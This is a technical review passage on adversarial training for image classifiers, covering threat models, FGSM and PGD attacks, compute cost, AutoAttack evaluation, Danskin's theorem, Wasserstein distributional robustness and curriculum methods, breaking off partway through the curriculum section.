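# Curriculum, ensemble and robust-optimisation variants of adversarial training: do they scale and generalise?

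## Adversarial training, its cost and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches machine-learning models to resist inputs that someone has altered to make them fail. An algorithm alters each training example to increase the current model's error as much as possible, and the model then trains on the altered version with the correct label. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and most of the evidence about it still comes from them. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, call it the most effective defence in practice but say it is still far from handling attacks perfectly. Making the altered examples takes far more computation than learning from them, and the method often protects only against the kind of alteration seen in training. Variants that use curricula, ensembles of models or objectives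 from robust optimisation aim to reduce the computation or improve the protection.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three colour values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Suppose an attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as 8/255 because they rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. This is about 3% of the full range, and a person comparing the original and altered pictures will usually see little difference, but a classifier may change its answer. An adversarial example is an input altered, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong.

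*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case. A network labelled a photograph of a panda correctly with 57.7% confidence, but after an imperceptible pattern was added, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence (figures as reproduced in *Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect as the sum of many small changes. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. If an attacker shifts every input value by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the changes move the sum the same way. The total shift is ε × m × n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a limit of 8/255 allows a shift of about 96 times the average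 weight size. Random noise of the same size does much less harm because its changes tend to cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which specifies which changes the attacker may make, how large they may be, and what the attacker knows. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the first two as the set of all inputs z whose distance from the original x is at most ε. The per-pixel limit above uses the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance, also common, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels.

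Most experiments use a few public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. SVHN has small photographs of digits from house numbers. ImageNet has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for evaluation.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the right label. Adversarial training puts the worst loss that the threat model permits in place of the loss on the original example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its usual form:

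$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its label and 𝒟 the distribution that supplies them; f is the model, θ its parameters, δ the alteration and L the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches for the alteration that raises the loss most with the model fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the average of those worst losses. Mądry and his co-authors trace objectives of this type to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still uses the formula with the same per-pixel limit.

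Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so every method approximates it. The quality of the approximation determines how much computation training takes and how much protection it gives.

### Two ways to approximate the attack

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

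The algorithm runs the image forward through the network to compute the loss, then backward to compute the gradient, which shows which direction to move each colour value to raise the loss. It then moves every value by the full ε in that direction. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the worst possible change. In a deep network the loss is nonlinear, so the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide by the end of the step.

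Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with the curvature by taking several small steps and measuring the gradient afresh at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is the projection that pulls the image back inside the limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 within a limit of 8, in units of pixel values. Their attack starts at a random point inside the limit. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves each colour value up or down by 2, and pulls back any value that is more than 8 from the original. Seven steps of 2 can move a value by 14, so without the projection it could end up outside the limit. An attack with K steps is called PGD-K, so this one is PGD-7.

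Training on one-step attacks can make a model look robust while leaving it vulnerable to multi-step attacks. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on examples from a one-step attack closely related to FGSM. Against that attack, with a perturbation limit of 8, the classifier labelled 74.5% of images correctly, compared with 27.2% for an ordinarily trained model. Against the multi-step version of the attack, it labelled only 3.0% correctly, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary model. Later work on single-step training also found catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks partway through training. Standard adversarial training, the baseline for every variant below, therefore means training on full-strength PGD examples from the start.

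### What it costs

The computation used in training can be measured in passes, where one pass is a forward and a backward computation through the network. Ordinary training needs one pass for each batch of examples. Training on PGD-10 examples needs ten passes to make the attack and one more to update the parameters, so by this count it takes eleven times as much computation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the general rule as T + 1 passes for an attack of T steps. Developers can't make the adversarial examples once and reuse them, because each example targets the current parameters, which change with every update. Once trained, the model needs no more computation per prediction than an ordinary one.

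Measured training times roughly match the pass count. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report 780 minutes for ordinary training of a CIFAR-10 network and 5,418 minutes for PGD-7 training, a ratio of 6.9, where the pass count predicts 8. *Fast is better than free* (2020) leaves the update out of its count and gives the slowdown as N times for N attack steps, which would be 7 here.

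Counting passes slightly overstates the compute that adversarial training needs, because an attack pass takes less than an ordinary training pass. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures compute in forward computations. An ordinary training pass takes about three: one for the forward computation and two for the backward computation, which produces gradients for both the parameters and the signals inside the network. An attack pass skips the parameter gradients and takes about two, so ten attack steps take 20. The training loss it uses, TRADES, compares the model's outputs on the original and altered images and adds another 7. Training on ten-step attacks therefore takes 27 forward computations against 3 for ordinary training, or about nine times as much compute. Counting passes is still good enough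 for comparing methods, provided one remembers that attack passes take less compute.

A factor of nine or eleven is tolerable on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it used to make the method impractical for most researchers. Shafahi and colleagues cite two earlier projects that needed 53 and 128 GPUs.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a specified attack alters them within a specified limit. Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. The wide network of Mądry's group reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% robust accuracy under PGD-20 at a limit of 8/255. Under the same attack, a comparable, ordinarily trained network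 in the experiments of Shafahi's group had 0.00%.

Measured robustness depends on the attack used. The same adversarially trained network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Croce and Hein later reduced the accuracy of the group's CIFAR-10 model to 44.04% with a stronger set of attacks. Each figure is only an upper bound on the true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist.

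Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but can often still succeed, because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model, creates adversarial examples against it and submits them to the target. This works less well than direct access, so good results against black-box attacks alone are weaker evidence of robustness. The network that kept 50.0% accuracy under a white-box PGD-7 attack kept 64.2% when the examples came from a separately trained copy of itself, and 86.0% when they came from a copy trained only on clean images.

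Gradient masking is the most common reason that defences have appeared more robust than they are. It occurs when misleading gradients keep an attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that several defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 were soon found to rely on it. Gradient masking can happen by accident. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision unchanged, but it pushes the classifier's confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero for this reason. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a gradient attack on the usual loss but fell to 40.22% under their full set of attacks.

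That full set is AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new defence:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss. It starts with large steps and halves them whenever progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR applies the same procedure to a loss that ignores the scale of the output scores, which removes the rounding problem. It tries to push each image into nine wrong classes in turn; on CIFAR-10 that is all of them.
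- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error.
- Square Attack is a black-box method. It searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries per image, and uses no gradients, so masked gradients cannot mislead it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks in AutoAttack. The combination is a much more reliable test than any single attack. For example, one defence kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. It has since become the common benchmark. *RobustBench* (2020), a public set of leaderboards, ranks defences by it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench lists more than 120 models, each with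 its AutoAttack accuracy and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still relies on AutoAttack.

### The variants, and what it means to scale and generalise

Curriculum methods start training with weak attacks and move to stronger ones as the model improves. Weak attacks often take fewer steps, so a curriculum may need fewer forward and backward passes. It is also meant to reduce the loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

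Ensemble methods use more than one model, and there are two kinds. Ensemble adversarial training trains a single model on adversarial examples made with other models, which are not used after training. An ensemble defence keeps several models and combines their outputs, or samples from them, at prediction time. It therefore takes more compute to run as well as to train, and it helps only to the extent that adversarial examples that fool one model do not fool the others.

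Robust-optimisation methods change the worst case that the model trains against. The standard objective uses the worst alteration of each input separately. Distributionally robust optimisation, the main example of these methods, instead minimises the worst expected loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data.

A variant scales if its gain over standard adversarial training persists on larger models and datasets with a practical amount of compute. Success on a small network is weak evidence of this, because network size affects the outcome even of standard adversarial training. Mądry's group found that small networks trained against PGD could end up assigning every image to the same class, while larger ones learned. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues got no benefit from using multi-step attacks in ImageNet training, and suspected that doing so would take much larger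 models.

A method can generalise in three senses, and it may succeed in one but fail in another. The first is generalising to new test data under the same attack. The main risk here is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.

The second is generalisation to attacks absent from training, such as those that use a larger perturbation limit, a different distance measure or another kind of change. Kurakin's group found that networks trained with one fixed ε became robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each example.

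The third sense concerns shifted data, where there is no attacker but the images differ from those in training, for instance because of blur or bad weather. *RobustBench* keeps separate leaderboards for such corruptions. They need their own test because a model can be much more accurate on corrupted images than under attack. The benchmark's ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 94.78% on clean images, 73.46% on corrupted images and zero under a worst-case attack.

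## Theory: what robust optimisation guarantees

Under the min-max objective, if the largest loss that the threat model permits on an input is small enough, no permitted alteration can change the model's answer on that input. Mądry and colleagues saw this guarantee as the objective's advantage over defences designed against particular attacks. But the guarantee applies to the true worst-case loss, and training uses an approximation of it on a finite set of examples. A useful proof has to show that training lowers the true worst-case loss and that this loss stays low on new examples.

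### Why training uses the gradient at the worst-case input

Write g(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, where S is the set of permitted alterations:

$$g(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\delta)$$

Gradient descent needs the gradient of g. It is not obvious how to compute it, because the worst alteration changes as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, solves the problem. If a single alteration δ* gives the largest loss, then

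$$\nabla g(\theta)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^{*})$$

A developer can therefore find the worst alteration, δ*, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss as usual. This works because δ* maximises the loss. A small change in the parameters may also shift the worst alteration, but the shift has a negligible effect on the loss compared with the direct effect of the parameters. Adversarial training relies on this result when it generates an adversarial example and then trains on it as an ordinary one.

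The theorem assumes that S is compact (closed and bounded), which the per-pixel limit satisfies. It also assumes that the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to the parameters, and most image classifiers violate this. Their usual activation function, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it has a kink at zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a more general version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an exactly optimal alteration. The paper includes an example in which a suboptimal alteration gives a gradient of zero, and training stops.

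*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which trains against several kinds of alteration at once, acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly. The theorem also requires the set of the attacker's options to be compact. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the attacker chooses a probability distribution over alterations instead of a single one. The set of such distributions may not be compact, so the proof of the corresponding theorem needs extra assumptions.

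Mądry's group tested how far PGD falls short by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images until the loss stopped rising. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. PGD therefore probably comes close to the highest loss that any gradient-based attack can reach, although the group accepted that isolated, much worse alterations might exist. The runs ended at different points. The alterations were almost at right angles to one another, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them. An image therefore has many nearly equal worst cases, but the simple form of Danskin's theorem requires exactly one.

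### When the update raises the worst-case loss

If several alterations tie for worst, the theorem gives something weaker. The rate at which g changes in a direction v is the largest of the rates for the tied alterations:

$$D_v\,g(\theta)=\max_{\delta\in S^{*}(\theta)} \langle v,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)\rangle$$

S*(θ) is the set of input alterations that maximise the loss. An update lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss for all of them. According to a corollary in the paper by Mądry's group, a gradient descent step computed at any one of them is enough to lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the corollary is false.

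Cevher's slides on *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* give a counterexample with a single parameter x, an alteration δ between −1 and 1, and the loss xδ. The worst-case loss is |x|. At x = 0, every δ gives the same loss. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the update moves x below zero and raises the worst-case loss, however small the step.

The same failure can also occur away from the minimum, where some direction would lower the worst-case loss. Suppose two alterations of an image tie for the highest loss, and their losses have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3) with respect to two parameters. A step of size t against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 10t but raises the second by 8t, so the worst-case loss goes up. The average of the two gradients is (1, 0), and a step against it lowers both losses by t.

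Latorre's group turned this idea into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). The algorithm makes several adversarial examples from each input and computes a gradient for each example. It then looks for the weighted combination of those gradients that best approximates the direction of steepest descent, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains. On CIFAR-10, the group found that robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD, and training was more stable. These gains came on networks with smooth activation functions and without batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales signals inside the network using averages over the current batch. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, and the group could not explain why.

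The objection is mathematically correct, and it matters in practice when two alterations are almost equally harmful, because an update can be large enough to make the slightly less harmful one the worst. But correcting the update direction has not produced a better method for the networks people usually train.

### The Wasserstein ball and its dual

Another way to secure the update is to change the problem so that each input has only one worst case. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) does this with a method called WRM, a form of distributionally robust optimisation in which the attacker changes the whole data distribution.

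To measure how far one distribution is from another, they use a Wasserstein distance. Moving an example from z₀ to z costs c(z, z₀), typically the squared distance between the two, and changing its label costs infinitely much. The Wasserstein distance W between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other. If P₀ is the distribution of the data, the attacker may choose any distribution P within a distance ρ of it. This set is the Wasserstein ball, and training aims to minimise

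$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]$$

Nobody can search over all distributions directly. Duality, a standard tool of optimisation, replaces the limit on movement with a price γ for each unit of it. Define the best result that an attacker can get from an example z₀ after paying this price:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\}$$

By this definition, ℓ(θ; z) is at most φ(θ; z₀) + γc(z, z₀) for every pair of points. Take the cheapest way of moving P₀ to some P inside the ball, and average this inequality over all the moves. The average cost is at most ρ, so the expected loss under P is at most γρ plus the average of φ. Every price thus gives an upper bound on the worst case. The full duality theorem is stronger, because the best price makes the bound exact:

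$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;z)]\}$$

The search over distributions is now a search for one number, γ, and a separate problem for each example. Sinha's group simplify further by fixing γ in advance and training the model to minimise the average of φ. For each training example, the algorithm starts at the original and takes gradient steps that raise the loss minus a penalty for moving away from it. It then updates the parameters using the gradient at the resulting point. The procedure resembles PGD training, with a penalty in place of the projection. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

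### When the inner problem has one solution

The penalty helps because it curves downwards. Let L be the largest rate at which the loss gradient changes as the input moves. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L, while the squared-distance penalty, multiplied by γ, curves downwards by 2γ. If 2γ is greater than L, their sum curves downwards everywhere. It is strongly concave, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it quickly. (Sinha's group write the condition as γ ≥ L because they assume only half as much curvature in the cost.)

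A one-dimensional example makes the condition concrete. Let the loss be z²/2, the penalty γ(z − z₀)² and the starting point z₀ = 1. The attacker maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}z^2-\gamma(z-1)^2$$

Setting the derivative z − 2γ(z − 1) to zero gives z = 2γ/(2γ − 1). At γ = 1, the attacker moves the point from 1 to 2. At γ = 5, the larger penalty limits the move to about 1.11. At γ = 0.5, the squared terms in the objective cancel and leave z − 0.5, which grows without limit, so there is no finite solution. The threshold is exactly 0.5 because the loss has curvature 1 and the penalty has curvature 2γ.

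Above the threshold, only one worst case exists, so Danskin's theorem applies in its simple form and the objection by Latorre's group does not arise. Sinha and his co-authors could also prove that training converges. After T updates, the average squared gradient of the objective is at most a term of order 1/√T, as in ordinary non-convex training, plus a fixed amount that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves the inner problem. The convergence theorem for dynamic training, a curriculum method, requires a similar concavity condition.

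The proof requires a loss that is smooth in the input, which rules out ReLU. For ReLU networks, finding the worst case is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. The group instead used ELU, a smooth activation function with a similar shape.

### The certificate and its range

The bound from duality also serves as a certificate, a figure that the worst-case loss provably does not exceed. After training on n examples, one computes the average of φ over them. For a chosen t, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ over the draw of the examples,

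$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\varepsilon_n(t)$$

The last term accounts for the difference between the training examples and the population they come from. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the model's complexity.

The certificate bounds the average loss, which also limits the share of images the model can misclassify. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy loss of at least 0.69, because the model gives the right class a probability of at most one half. If the certified loss were 0.069, at most 10% of the altered images could be misclassified.

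In the one-dimensional example with γ = 1, the attacker moves the point to 2, where the loss is 2 and the penalty is 1, so φ = 2 − 1 = 1. The certificate is therefore 1 + ρ. At ρ = 1, the amount the attacker moved the point, the certificate equals the worst-case loss of 2. At ρ = 0.25, the certificate is 1.25, but the true worst case is 1.125. The certificate holds for every ρ but is tight only when ρ equals the amount of movement that the chosen γ produces.

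In a network, that amount is small. The quadratic loss is unusual because its gradient grows without limit, so lowering γ towards 0.5 can produce moves of any length. Suppose instead that the loss never changes by more than G per unit of distance. At the attacker's best point, the slope of the penalty equals the slope of the loss, so 2γ times the distance moved is at most G. Since the proof requires 2γ to exceed L, no example moves farther than G/L. To defend against larger moves, a developer must lower γ below L/2. The inner problem may then have several peaks, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. In that case, the computed value of φ may be too small, which would make the certificate invalid. Sinha and colleagues therefore claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness and describe WRM with a small γ as a heuristic, like the other methods.

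Their experiments fit this account. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with γ at about 0.37. The inner problem met the strong-concavity condition for 98% of the training images. All the training methods reached at least 99% clean accuracy. Under projected-gradient attacks, WRM made fewer errors than training on one-step or multi-step adversarial examples when the attack limit was small, but more when it was large. The plotted certificates lay close to the measured worst-case loss near the trained level of robustness, but the plots left out the error term εₙ. The group acknowledge that bounds including it may be too large for security-critical use.

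A developer also cannot easily train WRM for a particular perturbation limit such as 8/255, because the developer sets only the penalty on perturbations, and their size then depends on training. In the experiments, Sinha's group trained WRM first and then set the perturbation size for the other methods to match the one WRM had produced.

### Standard adversarial training as a special case

The same duality covers standard adversarial training if the transport cost is zero when an image stays within a distance δ of the original and infinite otherwise. An attacker with any finite budget must then keep every image within δ, but can move it freely inside that limit. γ drops out, and φ becomes the largest loss within the limit, which is the inner maximisation of the min-max objective. Birrell and Shen (2026) treat PGD training this way in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization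 with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion using Wasserstein distances with an index p. To compute the distance, one raises each movement to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The largest movement dominates as p grows, and at p = ∞ it is the only one that counts, so every image has the same limit and the problem is again the standard one.

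With p = 2 the attacker has more freedom. If the root-mean-square movement of two images is limited to δ, the attacker can leave one image alone and move the other by 1.41δ. The attacker can move images close to the decision boundary just far enough to cross it and use the remaining movement on images farther away. A model that withstands this distributional attack therefore withstands the pointwise attack with the same δ, but the converse does not hold.

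The proof for WRM does not apply to standard adversarial training. There, the penalty on perturbations is constant within the allowed limit, so it does not offset the upward curvature of the loss, and the inner problem can have as many peaks as the loss.

### Wasserstein variants in practice

In 2022 Bui and colleagues used the distributional view to unify several training methods. In the version restated by Bai and colleagues, the attacker maximises a function of both the original and the altered image. With p = ∞, one choice of function gives PGD training and another gives TRADES, which adds the loss on the original image to a weighted measure of how much the model's output changes under attack.

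The framework also replaces the hard limit with a soft one. An alteration of up to 8/255 still incurs no penalty, but one of 9/255 is penalised for the excess instead of being forbidden. The attack exceeds 8/255 only when an especially damaging example lies just outside that limit. According to Birrell and Shen, Bui's group found in experiments that soft limits improved robustness.

A further extension weights the examples as well as altering them. In one version, an example's weight grows exponentially with its worst-case loss, so training concentrates on the examples where that loss is highest. With the scale parameter at 1, an example with a loss of 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a loss of 1. Birrell and Shen cite experiments in which this reweighting raised robustness further.

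Solving the full distributional problem at every update is impractical, so Bai et al. (2023) approximate the worst-case loss. For a small budget δ, their approximation is the ordinary loss plus δ times Υ, where Υ is an average of the sizes of the input gradients. With p = 2, Υ is the root mean square of these sizes, and the attack moves each image in proportion to its gradient. For example, if two images have gradients of size 1 and 3, Υ is 2.24, and the attack moves them by 0.45δ and 1.34δ. With p = ∞ and the per-pixel limit, the attack moves every image by the full δ, and the formula reduces to FGSM. Repeating small steps of this kind gives a distributional version of PGD.

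Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attack that maximises it wastes budget on such images. Bai and colleagues instead use a loss that is zero for them. They also derive estimates of robust accuracy that are much faster to compute than AutoAttack. These estimates become exact only as δ shrinks to zero, whereas the WRM certificate bounds the loss at a finite budget when its conditions hold. Bai and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and proposed two training methods, which they did not evaluate. They point out that earlier papers used distributional threats to motivate a training method but tested it only with pointwise attacks.

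*Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) later presented a training method with results. The method fine-tunes a network that is already robust to pointwise attacks. The developer first resets the last layer or adds a little noise to all the parameters, then trains for up to 20 more epochs (passes through the training set). The training uses the TRADES objective with a distributional attack at p = 2 and a budget of 8/255.

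In principle, that attack requires gradients from the whole training set before each update, because the images share one budget. The method instead estimates Υ from a random 10% of the set and keeps a running average. It then gives each batch a share of the budget according to the size of its gradients and runs a 20-step attack within the batch.

The group applied the method to five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They report better robustness to distributional attacks and no change in robustness to pointwise attacks. Gains were smaller for networks originally trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, but some of those networks still improved when fine-tuned only on the original dataset. These results come from 20-step gradient attacks, and the distributional attack was very similar to the one used in training. They show that a developer can add resistance to this distributional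 attack with a modest amount of computation. The group did not train a network against both threats from the start because that would take more computation.

### A different objective for the attacker

In all these methods, as in the original formula, the attacker maximises the same loss that training minimises. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake. Training aims to reduce the number of classification errors, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Training therefore minimises cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the number of errors (up to a constant factor). This is a reasonable way to reduce errors, but maximising the same bound is a poor way for the attacker to cause them, because the bound can rise while the number of errors stays the same.

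Suppose a model assigns an image to one of three classes. One alteration leaves the true class with a probability of 0.40 and the others with 0.30 each, so the model still answers correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. A second alteration gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, so the model answers wrongly, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first alteration and misses the one that causes an error.

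Robey's group have the attacker maximise the margin instead, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the true one. A positive margin means the model has made an error. The attack, called BETA (best targeted attack), maximises the margin separately for each wrong class and keeps the alteration with the largest one. The model then trains on that alteration with the usual cross-entropy, so the two sides have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. Cevher's slides include a theorem that an alteration with the largest possible margin also maximises the classification error. But the margin is still a non-concave function of the input, so gradient steps can miss its maximum.

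Cevher's learning curves show robust overfitting with PGD training but not with BETA, when training uses ten-step attacks and robust accuracy is measured under PGD-20. PGD-20 on cross-entropy is a weak test of this benefit, since the argument for BETA is that such attacks miss errors. BETA also needs much more computation. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong classes per image, so a ten-step attack towards each class takes 90 passes, compared with ten for PGD-10. ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, would need some shortcut.

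### From training examples to new ones

Even a perfect attack during training would establish robustness only on the training examples. The WRM certificate includes a term for this gap, and Birrell and Shen extended such results in 2026 to soft limits and reweighting. One of their theorems compares the lowest worst-case loss achievable on n training examples with the lowest achievable on the whole population. If losses lie between 0 and β, the probability that one exceeds the other by more than 2Dₙ + ε is at most

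$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\varepsilon^2 n}{\beta^2}\right)$$

With 50,000 examples, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.00005. The term Dₙ measures the complexity of the family of models and, under suitable conditions, falls to zero as n grows. A second theorem shows that, with high probability, the trained model's worst-case loss on the population is close to the best achievable, provided that training came close to the best solution on the sample. Unlike some earlier bounds, these bounds do not deteriorate when the attacker's budget is small and fixed, which is the usual case in adversarial training.

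Birrell and Shen conclude that the statistical bounds for robust training are not much weaker than those for ordinary training. This seems to contradict the 2018 paper *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, in which Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the learning method.

The argument uses simple artificial data, and a numerical example shows why it works. Each input is a list of 10,000 numbers. In one class the numbers follow a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s, and in the other class every sign is reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 hides the pattern. A learner can multiply a single example by its label (+1 or −1) and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the pattern contributes about 10,000 to the score in the right direction, while the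 noise typically contributes about 2,600 in either direction, so accuracy is above 99.9% after one example.

An attacker who shifts each number by 0.5 can change the score by 0.5 times the sum of the sizes of the weights, as in the linear account of adversarial examples by Goodfellow's group. Most of each weight is noise, and the average size is about 4.1, so the attacker can change the score by about 20,000 and almost always succeeds. If the learner averages ten examples, the noise partly cancels. The average size falls to about 1.5, which reduces the attacker's change to about 7,500, and the classifier withstands the attack on roughly 99% of inputs.

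In this setting, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions, while one example is enough for ordinary accuracy. This is compatible with Birrell and Shen's bounds, which are upper limits that must hold for difficult data and are about equally loose for ordinary and robust training. On easy data, ordinary training can do much better than its bound, but Schmidt's group found a case where robust training cannot.

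### What proofs cannot show about deep networks

For networks of realistic size, the statistical bounds are too loose to be informative. The term Dₙ depends on how many models are needed to represent the whole family to a given accuracy. For a network with d parameters, the logarithm of that number is roughly proportional to d. Setting it equal to d makes Dₙ about 12√(d/n). With a million parameters and 50,000 images, this is about 54, so the theorem allows a gap of more than 100 in a loss that cannot exceed 1. Trained networks generalise better than the bounds guarantee, for reasons these proofs do not capture.

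The concavity condition for WRM is also hard to verify because it depends on the largest curvature of the loss anywhere in the input space, and a developer can estimate the curvature only at particular points, such as the training images. Batch normalisation creates a different problem, because it makes the output for one image depend on the others in the batch, while the theory treats each example's loss separately.

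Every guarantee also depends on the chosen cost. A certificate for changes that are small in squared distance does not cover a rotated photograph or one taken in fog, because either can be very far from the original by that measure. Whether the cost matches what attackers do has to be tested empirically.

Finally, the convergence theorem for non-convex training guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, and the worst-case loss there can still be high. Mądry's small networks, which learned to give every image the same label, are an extreme example. They would classify only 10% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, even though no alteration to an image changes their answer.

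## Developers' experiments with curricula

Standard adversarial training uses full-strength attacks from the first update, before the network can recognise even unaltered images. Developers of curriculum methods argue that this wastes computation and can harm the final model. Their schedules differ mainly in how they measure attack strength: by the number of gradient steps, by how close the attack is to a maximum of the loss, or by whether it has already caused an error. Almost all the results below come from the groups that proposed the methods.

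### Adding attack steps when progress stalls

*Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) divides training into lessons. Lesson 0 uses unaltered images, lesson 1 uses one-step attacks, and each later lesson adds a step, up to 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. An attack with k steps moves each colour value by ε/k per step, so the total change never exceeds the perturbation limit ε, which is the same in every lesson.

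After each epoch, the algorithm attacks a separate validation set at every strength used so far and counts the images that the model classifies correctly at all of them. If this count has not improved for ten epochs, the algorithm restores the parameters that gave the highest count and starts the next lesson.

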